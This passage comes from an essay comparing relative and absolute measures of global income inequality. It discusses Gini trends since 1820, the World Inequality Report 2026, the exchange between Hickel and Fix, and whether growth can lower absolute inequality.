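Surveys also miss many of the richest people. According to Ravallion, when Sudhir Anand and Paul Segal added top incomes from tax records, the decline in relative inequality was evident only from 2005, with little trend before. Better data on the rich could therefore change estimates of past relative inequality considerably, but would hardly reverse the rise in absolute inequality, since the missing incomes are far above the mean. Anand and Segal are also among the few economists who have applied absolute measures to the world.

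Over the past two centuries, relative and absolute inequality have moved in opposite directions only recently. *The Three Eras of Global Inequality, 1820–2020* (Milanovic 2024) describes a steady rise in relative inequality from 1820 to 1950. *Global Inequality and Economic Growth* (Garcia Rojas, Yonzan and Lakner 2025) puts the Gini coefficient at around 0.50 in 1820 and around 0.70 just before the fall of the Berlin Wall. Average income also rose over that period, so absolute inequality must have risen too. In the World Bank's series, the coefficient then fell to 0.62 by 2019.

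The Covid-19 pandemic caused the largest increase in relative inequality in at least three decades. Recessions usually reduce absolute inequality, so it may have fallen in 2020 while relative inequality rose, the reverse of their earlier trends. *Revisiting the trends in global inequality*, a 2024 analysis of the World Income Inequality Database, projects that the decline in relative inequality will continue until at least 2028 and confirms that absolute inequality has risen since 1950.

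The World Inequality Report 2026 gives a less favourable picture of relative inequality because it follows the very rich more closely. According to its first chapter, World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*, the poorer half of the world's adults have an average income of about 5,100 dollars a year, and the richest tenth about 159,300. Since 1980 the average income of the poorer half has grown by 1.8 percent a year, and that of the richest tenth by 1.2 percent. The ratio between them has therefore fallen from about 41 to 31, while the gap has grown by about 70 percent, from roughly 91,000 to 154,000 dollars. But the incomes of the richest 0.1 percent have grown faster than 1.8 percent a year, so even the ratio between their incomes and those of the poorer half has risen.

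Forecasts for relative inequality differ. China's growth reduced world inequality for decades because the country was poor, but once its average income passes the world's, further growth will tend to increase inequality. The Global Development Institute finds that convergence among countries of the Global South has stalled since 2015. Garcia Rojas and colleagues think world inequality could rise if past growth patterns continue, or keep falling if today's poorest countries grow faster than richer ones. *Global Income Inequality by 2050* (2025) projects little change from 2023 under current policies. If that is right, the absolute Gini will rise by about the same percentage as mean income.

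Absolute measures have begun to appear in official publications but are still uncommon. *Trends in global inequality*, a policy brief from the United Nations University's research institute UNU-WIDER, charts the world's absolute Gini from 1950 to 2019 and discusses it before the relative measures. The World Inequality Report's chapter on global inequality gives shares, average incomes and growth rates, from which readers can calculate dollar gaps, but no absolute index. The World Bank uses the relative Gini for its figures on the world trend. Allègre mentions that France's inequality monitoring body now discusses the gap in euros between the country's richest and poorest tenths (about 49,000 a year) as well as the ratio.

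### Hickel and Fix

Hickel wants economists to give absolute measures whenever they announce that inequality is falling. In *Is Global Inequality Getting Better or Worse?* (2017), he discussed Milanovic's finding that the world's Gini coefficient fell from 0.69 in 1988 to 0.62 in 2013. In *How Not to Measure Inequality* (2019), written for the website Resilience, he says that the relative measure borders on "a kind of propaganda". He imagines a poor country whose average income rises from 500 to 1,000 dollars while a rich country's rises from 50,000 to 75,000. Relative inequality falls, but the gap grows from 49,500 dollars (he writes 45,500) to 74,000.

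Economists often defend relative measures by saying that an extra dollar matters less to the rich. Hickel thinks this supports the opposite conclusion. If a dollar is almost useless to a rich person and could change a poor person's life, giving it to the rich person is a waste, and the waste grows as the rich get richer.

In *Are We Measuring Inequality the Wrong Way?*, on the blog Economics from the Top Down, Blair Fix agrees that any dollar going to the rich could have gone to the poor. But Fix thinks Hickel confuses inequality with redistribution, since missing a chance to reduce inequality is not the same as increasing it. This is a good reply to Hickel's argument as he states it, which shows only that a different division of the new income would have been better. Someone who uses relative measures can agree with that and still believe that inequality fell.

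Fix mainly argues that a difference has no meaning without context. Twenty grams is a large difference between mice that weigh 10 and 30 grams, but negligible between two elephants. Like the earlier comparison of incomes of 1,010 and 1,030 dollars, this is a strong reason to doubt translation invariance, but it doesn't show that the right context is always a society's mean income. One could instead compare every gap with the cost of an adequate diet, which would rank societies in the same order as an absolute index does.

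The same problem affects Fix's explanation of why people think in absolute terms. He suggests that they call a gap of 100,000 dollars large because they unconsciously compare it with their own incomes. If so, they apply the same standard to every society, and their ranking of societies is still absolute.

Fix also imagines two mice that eat 4 and 5 kilocalories a day and two elephants that eat 40,000 and 50,000. An absolute index would rate the elephants as far more unequal than the mice. But elephants eat more because they need more, so they are no better fed than the mice. People in a rich country don't need ten times as much food as people in a poor one, and their higher incomes make them better off. The analogy would hold only if needs rose in proportion to income.

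Fix adds that relative measures avoid the difficulties of converting currencies. This is broadly true when comparing inequality within the United States with inequality within Ghana, but measuring inequality among all the people of both countries requires putting their incomes in the same currency. Ravallion reports estimates of the world's Gini coefficient of 0.65 with incomes adjusted for purchasing power and 0.81 at official exchange rates, so a relative index of world inequality also depends on how economists convert currencies.

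Hickel has a better argument about time. Some people defend relative measures by saying that if poor countries keep growing faster, the absolute gap will eventually close. He answers that rich countries may not allow this, and that the world can't wait many decades while environmental damage reduces the incomes of the poor. He is right that a gap that may close in 80 years still exists now. But defenders of relative measures don't need this prediction, because a falling ratio is also a fact about the present.

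He also asked almost 200 people what they thought economists meant by rising or falling inequality, and says that 95 percent described absolute gaps. That share is far higher than in the academic questionnaires, and higher than in Ravallion's own polls, where about half of respondents thought doubling all incomes raised inequality. In *Inequality Metrics and the Question of Power*, Hickel argues that even the absolute gap understates how much power money gives the rich. This may be true where money buys influence at fixed prices, but not where the rich have to outbid others.

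The two men disagree more about measurement than about politics. Fix also calls global inequality obscene and wants rich countries to consume less, so a person can evidently accept scale invariance and still object to the present distribution.

### Can absolute inequality fall while the world economy grows?

Absolute inequality can fall during growth if enough of the growth goes to people with low incomes. One more dollar for a person narrows her distance from everyone richer and widens her distance from everyone poorer. If she is below the median, more people are above her than below her, so the absolute Gini falls. Roope showed in 2015 that other indices also have a threshold below which an extra dollar reduces inequality, though at different incomes.

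For the standard deviation, the critical point is the mean. Differentiating the formulas for the other two measures puts it at the mean plus half of Krtscha's measure for that measure, and at the mean plus the whole of Krtscha's measure for the coefficient of variation. With the world figures for 2010, the results in dollars a year are:

| Measure | A small gain lowers the measure if the recipient's income is below |
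|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10,600 |
| Krtscha's measure | 25,100 |
| Coefficient of variation | 39,500 |

A raise for someone earning 20,000 dollars therefore increases inequality on the absolute measure and reduces it on the other two.

World growth has never been concentrated enough among the poor to lower the absolute Gini, which falls only if the Gini coefficient shrinks by a larger factor than the mean grows. With growth of 2 percent a year from 1990 to 2019, the coefficient would have had to fall from 0.70 to below 0.39, but it fell only to 0.62. For comparison, Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues give a coefficient of 0.41 for North America in 2010.

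Redistribution within countries would not have been enough to return absolute inequality to its 1975 level either. If every country had kept its 2010 average income but had Sweden's income shares, the world's absolute Gini would have been 6,043, far above the 3,964 of 1975. Even if everyone had received exactly their country's average, it would have been 5,569. To check that no other division within countries would have lowered inequality further, Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues used the variance, which can be split into inequality within countries and inequality between them. The part between countries alone was 141 million in 2010, compared with a total of 104 million in 1975. Average incomes in different countries would also have had to become closer.

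The result for Krtscha's measure is more hopeful. If every country had had Sweden's income shares, the measure would have been 18,191 in 2010, slightly below its 1975 level of 19,342. With Iceland's slightly less equal shares, it would have been 19,755, slightly above the 1975 level. On a centrist view, the world could therefore have doubled its average income without becoming more unequal, but only if nearly every country had become about as equal as the Nordic ones.

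Absolute inequality fell during growth in one region, the Middle East and North Africa, where the absolute Gini dropped from 3,204 to 2,090 between 1975 and 2010 while mean income rose by about 12 percent. But the sample contains different countries at different dates, so part of the change may not be real.

Otherwise, falls in absolute inequality have mostly come from recessions, and hardly anyone would want a recession for that reason. The political appeal of the two views can also reverse when incomes fall. In 1931 sailors in the British Navy's Atlantic Fleet opposed a pay cut of a shilling a day because it was a larger proportion of their pay than the officers' cut was of theirs.

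### Is an index that rises with growth informative?

Ravallion compared surveys from the start and end of 144 periods in developing countries. The correlation between the growth of mean income and the growth of the Gini coefficient was 0.18, while for the absolute Gini it was 0.90. An earlier study of 120 periods, published in 2004, found a correlation of −0.06 for the Gini coefficient.

The high correlation follows largely from the formula, because the mean usually changes much faster than the Gini coefficient. When an economy grows, its absolute Gini therefore usually rises. The size of the rise is more informative than its direction. From 1975 to 2010 the world's absolute Gini rose by 69 percent and mean income by 98 percent. Gaps therefore grew more slowly than incomes, but the fall in the Gini coefficient already shows this.

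That is a good reason not to publish the absolute Gini alone, but it doesn't show that the absolute view is mistaken. If gaps in purchasing power are what matter, growth usually increases inequality, and an accurate index has to rise. Predictability would be an odd reason to reject an index. Krtscha's measure is harder to predict. It fell by 10 percent from 2005 to 2010 while mean income rose by 18 percent, although the share of the world's population in the sample also fell, from 94 to 83 percent.

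The predictable rise is a more serious problem if a government aims to lower absolute inequality. Ravallion found that countries where the absolute Gini rose faster tended to reduce extreme poverty faster, with a correlation of −0.37, or −0.28 without one extreme case. A government that tried to stop the absolute Gini from rising might therefore keep many people poor. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues warn against giving absolute measures too much attention in poor countries, even if these measures capture the meaning of inequality better than relative ones.

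The danger is much smaller when absolute inequality is only one part of a judgement about welfare, as in the Gini welfare function. Under that function, the world's equally distributed equivalent income nearly tripled, from about 1,400 dollars a year in 1975 to 3,920 in 2010, while mean income only doubled.
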